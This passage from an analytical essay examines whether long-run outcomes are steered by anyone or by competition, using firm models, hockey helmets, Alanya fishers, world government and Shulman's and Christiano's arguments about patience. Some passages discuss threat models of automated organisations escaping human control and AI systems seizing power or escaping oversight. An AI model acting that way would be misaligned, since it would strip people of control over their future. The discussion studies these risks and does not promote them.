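In the earlier example of selection among firms, the number of cautious firms stayed at 90 while the number of incautious firms started at 10 and grew by 5 per cent a period, so the two types were equally common after about 45 periods. If the industry instead starts with 99 cautious firms and one incautious firm, the incautious firms catch up when 1.05ᵗ = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 periods. They reach 90 per cent of the industry after about 139 periods instead of 90, and their share continues to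 rise towards 100 per cent. The larger majority delays the change by 49 periods but doesn't prevent it. Even with 999 cautious firms and one incautious firm, the numbers would be equal after only about 142 periods.

Suppose instead that the 100 firms vote at the start on a binding rule that every firm must be cautious, including any firm that opens later. The 99 cautious firms want the rule and the incautious one doesn't, so the rule passes and the industry stays cautious. The table shows what happens when different numbers of firms are cautious and want the rule.

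| Cautious firms out of 100 | Periods until the types are equal, with no rule | Long-run result with no rule | Long-run result after a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 94 | Incautious | Cautious |
| 90 | 45 | Incautious | Cautious |
| 51 | 1 | Incautious | Cautious |
| 49 | Incautious firms already lead | Incautious | Incautious |

With no rule, the size of the majority affects only the date. After a vote, the majority's wish decides.

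A cautious firm has little influence in either case. With no rule, it can only run its own business carefully. In the vote, it has one ballot out of a hundred, and the rule would still pass by 98 to 2 if the firm changed sides. Even if 100 firms tossed coins to decide how to vote, one more firm would have only about an 8 per cent chance of breaking a tie. So measuring how much each firm can do wouldn't show which industry follows its firms' wishes.

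The lone incautious firm is an exception. Without a rule, it could keep the whole industry cautious by becoming cautious itself before it multiplied. But the reward for being incautious would remain, so the industry would stay cautious only as long as no other firm took its place.

### Hockey players without helmets

Ice hockey players once had much the same problem. In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a serious head injury from a hockey stick. Schelling cites a player who told *Newsweek* soon afterwards that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one because the others didn't. The player said nobody would mind if the league made them all do it. Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling writes that people who watched hockey on Boston television knew he hadn't.

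According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players skate without helmets when left to choose for themselves, but almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. One newspaper column is weak evidence of how players vote, though the player's remark in *Newsweek* fits it well. If the column is right, the players' wishes are the same in both cases, and whether they wear helmets depends on whether they decide separately or together.

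The players also wanted conflicting things. *Newsweek* reported that many believed a helmet would make them play worse, and others feared ridicule. A rule requiring helmets would remove both worries, because opponents would have the same handicap and look just as silly. It wouldn't satisfy a player who found helmets uncomfortable. If most players had felt that way, they wouldn't have been in a trap, because playing without helmets would have been what they jointly wanted.

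### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six cases. For the consumer market, the outcome is what is on sale, and for the language-model market, it is the collapse in accuracy when the experimenters charged for tokens.

| Case | Would other wishes change it? | Would other parties change it? | Could they have agreed to it beforehand? | Can they change the rules together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
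| Election | Yes | Yes, if they had other views | Usually | Yes |
| Consumer market | Yes | Yes, if they had other tastes | Usually | Yes, through a legislature |
| Early agriculture | No | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Race between two developers | No | Only if they minded losing less | No | Only if they could enforce a deal |
| Language-model market | No | Probably not | The agents had no view | No, but the experimenters can |
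| Production web | No | Not in Critch's stories | No | People can't, but the companies might |

The difference between diffuse control and control by nobody is clearest when elections are compared with early agriculture. Voters get a different government if enough of them want one, but foragers had no comparable way to stop the spread of farming.

The tests give different results for the race between two developers. The developers' wishes have no effect while each decides separately, but if they can enforce an agreement to stop, they have control whether or not they use it. The rules test should decide such cases, because a party's control includes what it could do by coordinating. If the developers can't enforce an agreement and nobody else can impose one, nobody controls the race.

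An election can fail the bargaining test even though the voters are in control. The losing side may hate the result so much that it would rather have fought a civil war. The result then lies outside the bargaining range, although the majority chose it and could choose differently next time. The bargaining test is therefore a better test of whether an outcome was acceptable to everyone than of whether anyone controlled it.

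In the production web, whether control is diffuse or absent depends on which parties one considers. In the version where banks adapt, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. So people have lost control, or could regain it only through a terrible war. The companies may have more control. In the fast version, three automated organisations begin covering the Earth with factories, and Critch has them agree to divide the planet and the space above it to avoid a conflict. Parties that can agree on that might also be able to agree to slow down, if they ever wanted to.

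### Parties who could coordinate but do not

Suppose the industry of 100 firms has a trade association that could pass the rule on caution at any meeting, but nobody proposes it. The incautious firms multiply just as they would if no association existed, so an observer who saw only the growth figures could not tell that the firms were able to stop this. The firms still have control, because they could change course if they wanted to.

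The original firms can lose their ability to choose by waiting. If every firm has a vote, including the new ones, the rule would pass by 99 votes to 98 in period 94 and fail by 103 to 99 in period 95. After that, the industry still follows the wishes of the majority, but competition has decided who is in the majority. Someone who applied the wishes test only in period 139 would find firms that were content with an incautious industry and able to change it, but would miss that the original firms had once been able to choose and never did.

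In real cases, it is often unclear whether a meeting would be enough. Assadi discusses two countries that might go to war and agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. They could avoid war by dividing the disputed resources in proportion to their chances. But with 60 per cent of the resources, the first country would be stronger and could demand the rest, so the second might prefer to fight at once. Both can see that a deal would be better than war, but they can't make one unless something holds the first country to it.

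Parties "could coordinate" only if they could reach an agreement and keep it. Whether they can keep it depends partly on whether they can see who breaks it. Schelling notes that anyone can count the cars with snow tyres, but a person who fouls a public pond may leave no trace. A helmet rule needs little enforcement because thousands of spectators can see who is breaking it. Swimmers may all promise to keep a pond clean and still have no way to tell who is lying.

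Parties may also fail to coordinate because each wrongly thinks that nobody else wants a change. A secret ballot could correct this quickly, so they are in a much better position than the two countries. It would be misleading to say that nobody is in control if the parties only need to ask one another a question. If they could learn the answer only after decades of research, it would be more reasonable to say that they don't yet have control.

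The parties also do not have to do everything themselves. The potteries that petitioned Parliament in 1863 had failed to agree among themselves, but unlike early farmers and foragers, they had a legislature they could ask for an agreement.

### An outcome that everyone likes but nobody steered

If every Stone Age forager had longed for a world of farms, they would eventually have got one. But the same would have happened if they had dreaded it, so they would have had no control over the outcome. Barry would call this luck. As *power and luck* explains, he thinks a person's chance of getting what she wants depends partly on her power and partly on what would have happened if she had done nothing.

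The bargaining test can't detect this, because the foragers would gladly have agreed to a world of farms. The wishes test can, because it only requires us to suppose that the foragers had wanted something else.

Diffuse control belongs to the group, and you can't measure it by adding up how often each member decides the result. Each of the 99 firms that vote for caution would have got its way even if it hadn't voted, so by Barry's standard it has good luck and almost no power. Together, though, the 99 firms control the result, because the rule would have failed if they had voted the other way.

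An outcome is under diffuse control if it responds to what people want, even if nobody aims at it. No customer sets out to make brown bread half of all the bread on sale, and no baker needs to, but customers still control what is on the shelves because bakers would bake something else if tastes changed. The spread of farming, by contrast, apparently didn't respond to what people wanted.

### A market whose designer could still change it

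Suppose an online marketplace lists the cheapest sellers first. Sellers cut costs to reach the top of the list, and the quality of their goods falls. No seller can reverse this alone, and thousands of sellers around the world have no way to make an agreement. But the owner of the marketplace could start listing the sellers with the lowest return rates first, so the owner has control over the decline in quality even though the sellers don't. The experimenters who ran the language-model market were in the owner's position.

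An owner can have this control without having planned or even noticed the decline. She can't correct a problem she doesn't know about, but she can look at the returns. If the goods had a hidden fault that took thirty years to appear, she would have much less control, because by then it might be too late to change the list.

Critch describes preventing harmful agent-agnostic processes as a problem of *mechanism design*, the economists' term for choosing rules under which people who pursue their own aims produce a desired result. The approach is promising if somebody can choose the rules, but designers may face competition themselves. If a rival marketplace still lists the cheapest sellers first, bargain hunters may go there, and the first owner may have to change her list back. In the version of the production web where banks adapt, countries with strict regulations face the same pressure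 from countries with loose ones.

The next step is to apply the same tests to the designers. The owners of the two marketplaces might agree on a common list, or a government might require one. If governments are also competing for business, the tests apply to them too. Somebody is in control if a party or group at any level can change the rules without losing its place to a rival. Otherwise, nobody is in control, even if the market has many designers.

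### Whether the difference is one of kind or degree

People can be more or less able to coordinate, although the definition of control by nobody sounds absolute. If control comes in degrees, as Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D's account suggests, the world could move gradually from control by nobody to diffuse control, and it might be impossible to name the year it happened.

The industry of 100 firms shows how far this is right. Suppose the cautious firms can't ban carelessness but can persuade a government to tax it, and the tax reduces the growth of incautious firms from 5 per cent a period to 1 per cent. With 99 cautious firms and one incautious firm at the start, the two types become equally common after about 462 periods instead of 94. The tax gives the cautious firms a lot of influence over how fast the change happens, but not over its direction. Even if the tax reduced that growth to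 0.1 per cent, the two types would still become equally common after about 4,600 periods.

If a slightly higher tax makes the incautious firms shrink, they eventually disappear. Slow growth and slow decline differ very little over the next hundred periods, but they lead to completely different final results. So diffuse control and control by nobody may differ only in degree over a century, and still differ in kind over the very long run that writers on the far future have in mind.

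This assumes that the growth rates never change. A delay of several hundred periods would give the cautious firms many chances to win a stricter law, if they stayed strong enough to use them. A party that can only slow a process may therefore have more control than it appears to. But if the tax also made everyone less worried about the problem, the firms might waste the extra time.

How much the parties would have to sacrifice to change direction is also a matter of degree. The governments in Critch's story could perhaps still stop the production web by fighting a civil war, whereas a hockey league needs only to hold a meeting. A government that had to sacrifice most of what it wanted to protect wouldn't be bringing about a future it preferred, so it would be odd to say simply that both have control. If every available alternative requires a greater sacrifice than anyone would willingly make,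 the parties can interfere with the process but can't direct it anywhere they want to go.

### Steering without a single chooser

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think deliberate steering doesn't need a single chooser. In their view, a world of people with very different preferences could steer itself if those people were good enough at foreseeing problems and could coordinate to avoid them. Individuals could still make most decisions. They suggest a liberal democracy with a sufficiently well-informed electorate could be an example. They expect decentralised steering to face extra hurdles, but probably not insurmountable ones.

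The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, did this on a small scale. Assadi recounts, from the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, that in the 1970s they agreed to limit the number of fishing licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats wouldn't interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved to the next one every day, so everybody had a turn at the best spots over the year. The fishers watched one another and enforced the rules themselves.

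This arrangement passes the wishes test and the rules test. If most of the fishers had wanted larger catches or a different rotation, they could have changed the system without an outsider's approval. It also shows how good rules can make cheating easy to detect, since a fisher who finds another boat at her spot knows at once that someone has broken the agreement.

Alanya is a single fishing town, where the fishers knew who else was involved, could see what they were doing, and had only one resource to protect. People who wanted to steer the world's long-run future together would also need to foresee effects that nobody has yet observed, and to bind newcomers who may not exist for centuries. So Alanya is evidence that steering can be decentralised, but not that this would be feasible for the whole world.

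Decentralised steering also doesn't have to end competition. In the industry of 100 firms, a single rule about caution would be enough, and the firms could keep competing over everything else.

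## What could end or outlast the competition

A binding rule would keep the industry of 100 firms cautious only as long as somebody enforced it. Competition may not last either. A race that nobody can redirect today could end next century because one side wins, or because the racers learn to make agreements they can keep. Somebody would then take control after a period in which nobody had it.

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent competition from determining the long-run future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but have effects nobody wants. Many parties could agree to avoid those practices without a common government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could survive while ignoring its competitors. Each condition makes it possible to choose the future but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. A world government might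 never use its power to steer the future, or might find out too late what it should have banned.

### A government with no rivals

A state that taxes a harmful but profitable practice may fall behind states that don't. A world government wouldn't have this problem. Assadi starts from Max Weber's definition of a state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. A world state would have that monopoly wherever people lived, including on other planets.

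Over very long periods, living things and human societies have formed larger and larger units. Life went from single cells to sponges to wolf packs, and societies went from bands of foragers to towns, then empires, then a world economy with one or two superpowers. A world government could be the next step. But Assadi also points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, so competition has continued throughout this history.

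States might give up their power voluntarily, but today's international bodies can do little to a country that defies them. The International Atomic Energy Agency withholds help with civilian nuclear power from countries it thinks are building illegal weapons, but it can't force them to stop. Hanson has suggested that national elites are merging into a global one, which might slowly turn into a kind of world government. A world government might also come from somewhere nobody expects. Someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Byzantines with the Persians, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

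A country could also conquer the others if its economy grew much faster than theirs. If machines could do all the work, a country could invest its output in more machines, which would produce more output to invest. Assadi says the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure looks too high. Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same rise would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, its output would have to rise more than 100-fold relative to the rest of the world's.

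Several countries might also speed up at about the same time, and even a huge economic lead might not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. But a country that learned to block nuclear missiles before anyone else might conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

The main doubt about a world government is whether it would last. If it broke up after a million years, its successors would compete again, with most of the Earth's habitable future ahead of them. In space, it would also have to govern people too far away to police.

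Bostrom suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey a few basic laws. One law would require them to make sure that their descendants had the same desire, and to check more carefully as technology improved. If each generation in a line of colonies has a one in a thousand chance of rebelling, the chance that the line rebels within a thousand generations is 63 per cent. But if better checks halve that risk with each generation, the chance that it ever rebels is at most 0.2 per cent. Bostrom adds that a world government could put off settling distant space until it had the technology to carry out this plan.

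### Agreements between rivals

In "The Tragedy of the Commons", Garrett Hardin assumed that only a state could stop people from ruining a resource they share, either by managing it or by dividing it into private property. Ostrom showed that people often solve the problem themselves. The fishers of Alanya took turns at the best spots, and Assadi also mentions her work on farmers in Switzerland and Japan who have protected common land for centuries without relying on the state. But agreements between countries are harder to monitor, because a government can't see what is happening in another country's laboratories as easily as a Swiss farmer can see whose cows are on the pasture.

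Assadi takes his account of why states fail to agree from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so it seems rational leaders should always prefer a deal. Suppose two countries both claim land worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The first can expect 50 from a war and the second 30. Both would do better with any split that gave the first country between 50 and 70.

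They may still fight if they don't have the same information. If the second country mistakenly thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it expects 60 from a war and will offer no more than 40. The first country could correct the mistake by revealing its secret weapons, but the second might then work out how to defeat them. Simply claiming to have such weapons wouldn't help, because a weak country would make the same claim.

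Two countries may fight because neither can guarantee that it will keep a deal, and any land one gives up could help the other take the rest.

Technology might help rivals verify each other's claims and make binding promises. Some cryptographic methods let one party prove a claim without revealing anything else, so a country might one day be able to prove that its weapons work without showing how. Reliable lie detectors could reveal whether a leader means to fight. To make promises more binding, Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries signing an environmental treaty deposit a large sum, which they would lose if they broke the treaty.

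A deposit would solve the prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers. With a deposit of more than 1 point, each would do better by being careful, whatever the other did. But the developers would need somebody to hold the deposits and decide whether either had cheated. They would also need to be able to afford large enough deposits, which could be impossible if each expected the winner to gain control of the world.

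Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement on both of them. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard this could be. Entrants had to write software for inspectors checking whether an object was a nuclear warhead, and the code had to look legitimate to expert judges while secretly letting fakes through. The winning program would accept an object with only a tiny amount of nuclear material in it, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

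Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly, by showing each other their code and changing themselves so that they have to keep their promises. Anyone confident of this might reasonably think an evolutionary future very unlikely, but Assadi isn't convinced. If future systems resemble today's, they may understand their own code little better than we understand our brains. Technology may also improve deception as much as transparency. And even if AI systems did reach an agreement, it might not include people.

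Coordination would be easier if people wanted more similar things. They might converge on the same moral views, or find that many of their political disagreements were really about facts. Wealth could also help, because someone with a thousand houses has less reason to risk her life for another thousand than a homeless person has to risk hers for one. Assadi cites a paper by Ben Garfinkel which argues that as people get richer, they become satisfied quickly enough that conflict loses its appeal. But this depends on human psychology, and a digital mind that wanted as many copies of itself as possible would never be satisfied.

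### When defence is easier than attack

For thousands of years, the sea protected foragers on the Andaman Islands from the farmers who displaced foragers elsewhere. Farmers couldn't reach the most remote islands until ships improved. The islanders didn't need a treaty to keep a way of life that would have failed in open competition, and some of them still live that way.

A strong defensive advantage would let societies everywhere survive without matching their rivals' strength. A peaceful community that could stop any invader with few resources would be safe even if its neighbour had more factories. Distance might eventually provide this protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them. But this would protect only societies that still existed by then, and it wouldn't undo whatever competition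 had already done to their values.

Assadi says it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence. The Andamanese didn't create their defensive advantage and couldn't preserve it when other people built better ships. Communities that relied on defence for billions of years would need their advantage to survive every new invention, or would need inventions to stop.

### Competing now and choosing later

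A society that values something other than growth may not need protection at the start. It could compete as hard as its rivals until it is safe, and then pursue what it values. Assadi knows of no earlier version of this argument than the one Shulman made about space in 2012.

Suppose one civilization wants to fill the stars with people leading rich, happy lives, and another only wants to spread. Shulman argues that the first can spread almost as fast if it leaves happiness until later, even though the second devotes no resources to happiness at all. The first civilization's ships would have to carry some extra instructions, which he thinks might slow them down by only one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is a delay of less than four days at close to the speed of light.

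The argument depends on the race having an end. Because the universe is expanding, ships can reach only a limited number of galaxies. If there were always more unclaimed galaxies ahead, even a tiny handicap would eventually make the slower civilization lose almost everything.

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) applies the same reasoning more widely, arguing that selection favours patience and not selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has to survive and gather resources until then. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and earn 5 per cent a year. One spends 3 per cent of her wealth each year and the other spends 1 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 2 and 4 per cent. After a century, the patient investor has about seven times as much as the other, whether she is saving for herself or for other people.

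Christiano expects the most influential people in a thousand years to be those who care today about what happens then. He thinks most of them would want good things, because people tend to be more high-minded about the distant future than about next week. In 2019 he used the name *strategy-stealing assumption* for the idea that one party can copy whatever its rivals do to gain influence. A party that can do this needn't give up its own goals to keep up with them.

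Christiano gives two reasons why people haven't usually behaved like this. Animals and people mostly act on short-term drives, so those that directly wanted food or territory did better than those that would have had to work out why they needed them. People also can't pass on their values exactly. A woman may set up a foundation to cure malaria, but it has to hire staff, and after a few generations the staff may prefer to fund the opera. Christiano thinks machine intelligence could remove both obstacles, if people can build systems that plan ahead and keep the same goals.

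### What might be left after the race

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) considers a race to colonize space in which colonists use up most of what they find just to travel a little faster, for example by taking whole solar systems apart to build rockets. Shulman accepts that the patient civilization would have to do some of this too, because its rival would otherwise claim more space. He expects the patient civilization to stop as the reachable universe fills up, since it gains nothing from speed when there is nowhere left to go.

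In reply to Shulman, Hanson agreed that a patient party that started with a large part of the frontier could end up with a large part of the resources nobody had burned. But he pointed out that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

Suppose the race destroys 90 per cent of the resources and each civilization gets half of what remains. The patient one's values have survived a race it never controlled, and it can finally build its happy societies, but with only 5 per cent of the original resources instead of the 50 per cent it could have had by dividing the stars peacefully at the start.

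In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013) agrees with Christiano that competition may not eliminate altruism, but he expects altruism to remain a minority value because selfish people can be patient too. Rich people and companies already plan for the long run, and he doesn't see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone take power from them. An egoist who expected to live for billions of years would have as much reason as any altruist to plan that far ahead.

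Christiano's main point survives Tomasik's objection. If patient egoists and patient altruists compete equally well, selection favours neither, and the balance between them depends on how many of each there were at the start. But Tomasik also thinks people often help others because of feelings rather than a long-term plan, as when someone feeds a stray cat out of pity. He thinks evolution hasn't yet removed these feelings, and competition might weed them out.

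In his exchange with Critch, Christiano estimated how slowly a less competitive party would lose ground. If the average saver puts aside 99 per cent of her income and one person puts aside only 95 per cent, he said, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, her share falls by even less, a little under a third. She would then be nearly 7,000 times richer than she was, compared with 10,000 times if her share hadn't changed.

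Bostrom distinguishes agents who lose everything to their competitors from agents who keep what they have but own a shrinking share of the total. He doubts the second group could protect their property forever. Even if they could, he would count the result as a disaster, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

Critch accepted that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He was more worried about the beginning, when short-sighted organisations that care only about power might quickly get ahead. A company with a sound plan for the next century may still go bankrupt in its second year. Christiano similarly says that a competitor that can't think about the future will be weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else.

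### The premises that decide the matter

The argument that values can survive competition depends on several assumptions, which are more likely to hold for some values than for others.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A party can keep its values while it competes | New members or altered minds may want something else |
| It can postpone what it values | Living people need food and care now |
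| It can compete almost as well as parties that care only about growth | Faster or cheaper rivals may win early |
| It can keep enough resources to use later | The race may burn them, or a neighbour may take them |

The first assumption seems the most important, since waiting is useless if the party that finally gets to choose no longer wants what it was waiting for. Computers can check copies for errors, so digital minds needn't change at random from one generation to the next. But Bostrom warns that minds could also change through learning, growth or new abilities, in ways nobody can fully predict. An upload could guard against this by appointing an unaltered copy of itself to reverse any change it would have rejected beforehand. That would protect its values, but it might also prevent changes that would help it compete.

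A reader of *Why might the future be good?* suggested to Christiano that the first systems people could build with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against rivals, although they might survive without them. If so, protecting those values would take a world government or an agreement, and people couldn't compete now and choose later instead. Christiano replied that he hadn't dealt with how values might change during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle the problem above 50 per cent but below 90.

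Whether a party can postpone acting on its values depends on what they are. A civilization that wants concert halls can keep the plans and build the halls in a billion years, but parents can't put off looking after their children until the competition is over. Bostrom's uploads may not be able to postpone consciousness either, unless they leave reliable instructions for some mindless successor to bring it back.

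### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi uses his three conditions to work out how likely an evolutionary future is. Let *G* stand for a world government, *C* for strong coordination and *D* for a strong defensive advantage. Then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no *G*) × P(no *C*, given no *G*) × P(no *D*, given no *G* and no *C*).

He doesn't recommend particular probabilities. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no world government forms. If none does, there is a 60 per cent chance that strong coordination is missing too. If both are missing, there is a 70 per cent chance that defence has no strong advantage. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21 per cent.

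The second and third probabilities have to take account of the earlier ones. If the world fails to form a government, distrust between rivals may be the reason, and it would make other agreements harder too. Someone who thought coordination had an even chance in general should probably give it a lower chance in a world that had already failed to unite.

The result is a lower bound because an evolutionary future could happen even if one of the conditions held. In the example, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one of them holds. If competition still determined the future in a tenth of those cases, the total probability would rise to about 29 per cent.

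The formula also assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are missing. Assadi says it is difficult to see how people could avoid one without any of them, but it may be possible. Competition could stay too weak to change much, or happen to take the world where the leading parties wanted it to go. If an evolutionary future were only 80 per cent likely without the three conditions, that route would contribute about 17 per cent instead of 21.

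The 21 per cent figure should also be lower if something else might happen first. A 10 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or AI systems seize power would reduce it to about 19 per cent.

The formula also depends on what counts as having a world government. One that lasted a century would make little difference over a billion years, and one that formed after competition had changed people's values might come too late. So P(no *G*) should be the chance that no world government forms early enough and lasts long enough to choose the future, which is higher than the chance that no world government ever exists.

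Assadi concludes that people need to be very confident that at least one condition will hold before they can dismiss an evolutionary future. This doesn't require great confidence in any one of them. Someone who gave each of the three conditions about a 79 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones had failed, would get a lower bound of about 1 per cent on the chance of an evolutionary future. This bound covers only the case in which all three conditions are missing. She would still have to estimate how often people who could choose their future would fail to do so.

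### Whether somebody eventually takes over

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think deliberate steering will very likely take over at some point, partly because people may gain more foresight and get better at coordinating, and AI could help with both. They also think steering might last once it had enough influence, because those doing it could see new forces coming and decide which ones to allow.

If competition can end but control, once gained, is permanent, even a small chance of a takeover becomes large over time. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each century that some person or group gains lasting control. The chance that this has happened is 63 per cent after 10,000 years and more than 99 per cent after 50,000. On these assumptions, a world that nobody controls is almost certainly temporary.

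But competition might become permanent too. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each century that competing colonists spread so far apart that nobody can ever bring them under control. Then the chance that somebody ever takes over is only about one in two. And if whoever takes control can later lose it, periods with and without control may alternate. With a 1 per cent chance of gaining control each century and a 0.5 per cent chance of losing it, somebody would be in control about two-thirds of the time in the long run.

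Nobody knows the real numbers, and AI could change all of them. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D warn that it might make competition much harsher. Companies today can spend money on things their owners care about partly because their competitors need time to expand, and partly because those competitors employ people with consciences. AI competitors might have neither limitation. They expect that even these AI systems would mostly work for people or organisations that could eventually make an agreement, unless too many of the systems escaped oversight. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D also allow that the world might become more complicated faster than anyone's foresight improved.

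AI could also make institutions last much longer. Assadi cites *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which gives several reasons why a civilization run by advanced AI might be able to preserve its values. Human institutions often change because people die and their successors disagree with them. Written constitutions don't prevent this, because some of what the founders meant is lost when they write it down. An AI system that never died and kept its original goals could avoid both problems.

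This is a good reason to think that a world government could last, but not that one will form. Two rival states could each hand power to a permanent AI system with fixed goals, and the two systems could continue the arms race forever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that a balance of power between agents with different goals might never settle. Better institutions could prolong a situation in which nobody is in control if each preserved one side of the conflict.

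### The risks of stopping the competition

Alexander ends his essay on Moloch by calling for "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values." He thinks this is the only way to prevent competition from eroding those values. Earlier, he admits that central control risks a Stalin, while freedom from it leaves people in multipolar traps. Carlsmith reads him as ultimately choosing to risk a Stalin.

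Carlsmith shares many of the fears behind this choice, but he worries about how closely the guardian resembles the danger. People who fear a hostile AI say it would want to rule the universe and use everything in it for its own purposes, yet they want the guardian to do the same for theirs. If the AI's goals are the only thing wrong with it, everything depends on giving the guardian the right goals, and each group will tend to trust its own.

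Carlsmith also thinks people have good reason to distrust anyone who wants that much power, even for a good cause. People have often done harm by trying to control too much, whether they were planning an economy, designing a perfect city or trying to fix a spouse. Societies developed individual rights and checks and balances partly because of what happened when rulers weren't bound by them. He still supports some controls, such as regulating nuclear weapons and banning people from making biological weapons in their basements, and would accept similar limits on AI if the same reasoning applied.

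The guardian may not be the only way to end or outlast the competition. Carlsmith points out that Alexander's argument depends on how much good values hinder an agent in competition, and on how well very intelligent agents would coordinate without a ruler. If Shulman and Christiano are right that agents can keep their values through a long competition while giving up little, the case for putting one guardian over everyone weakens. There would still be some reason for a guardian if the race destroyed most of what the survivors wanted to use.

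Bostrom's singleton could be much less intrusive than Alexander's gardener. It might interfere very little with most people's lives, and it could allow experiments as long as it could intervene if they threatened its constitution. But even a government that enforced only one law, against building dangerous minds, might have to inspect every large computer in the world. It would also need enough power to defeat anyone who resisted, and somebody could later use that power for other purposes.

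Assadi warns that efforts to stop competition could increase other risks. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could last much longer than earlier dictatorships. Its leaders would have no free country to compare it with and could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. They might even prefer stagnation, because forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes would threaten them. Hanson raises a milder worry, that a world government with no competitors might slowly decay.

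Stopping the competition might not end the suffering that people associate with it. Tomasik thinks a future without Darwinian competition would probably be better, since everyone would waste less on fighting. But a united civilization could still run simulations of wild animals eating one another, or build minds that learn through pain.

Assadi suggests that encouraging coordination among many parties may be more promising than promoting a world government. Members may be able to leave an agreement that turns out to be oppressive. But that freedom also makes it harder to stop a competition, because a member that leaves may get ahead of everyone who stays.
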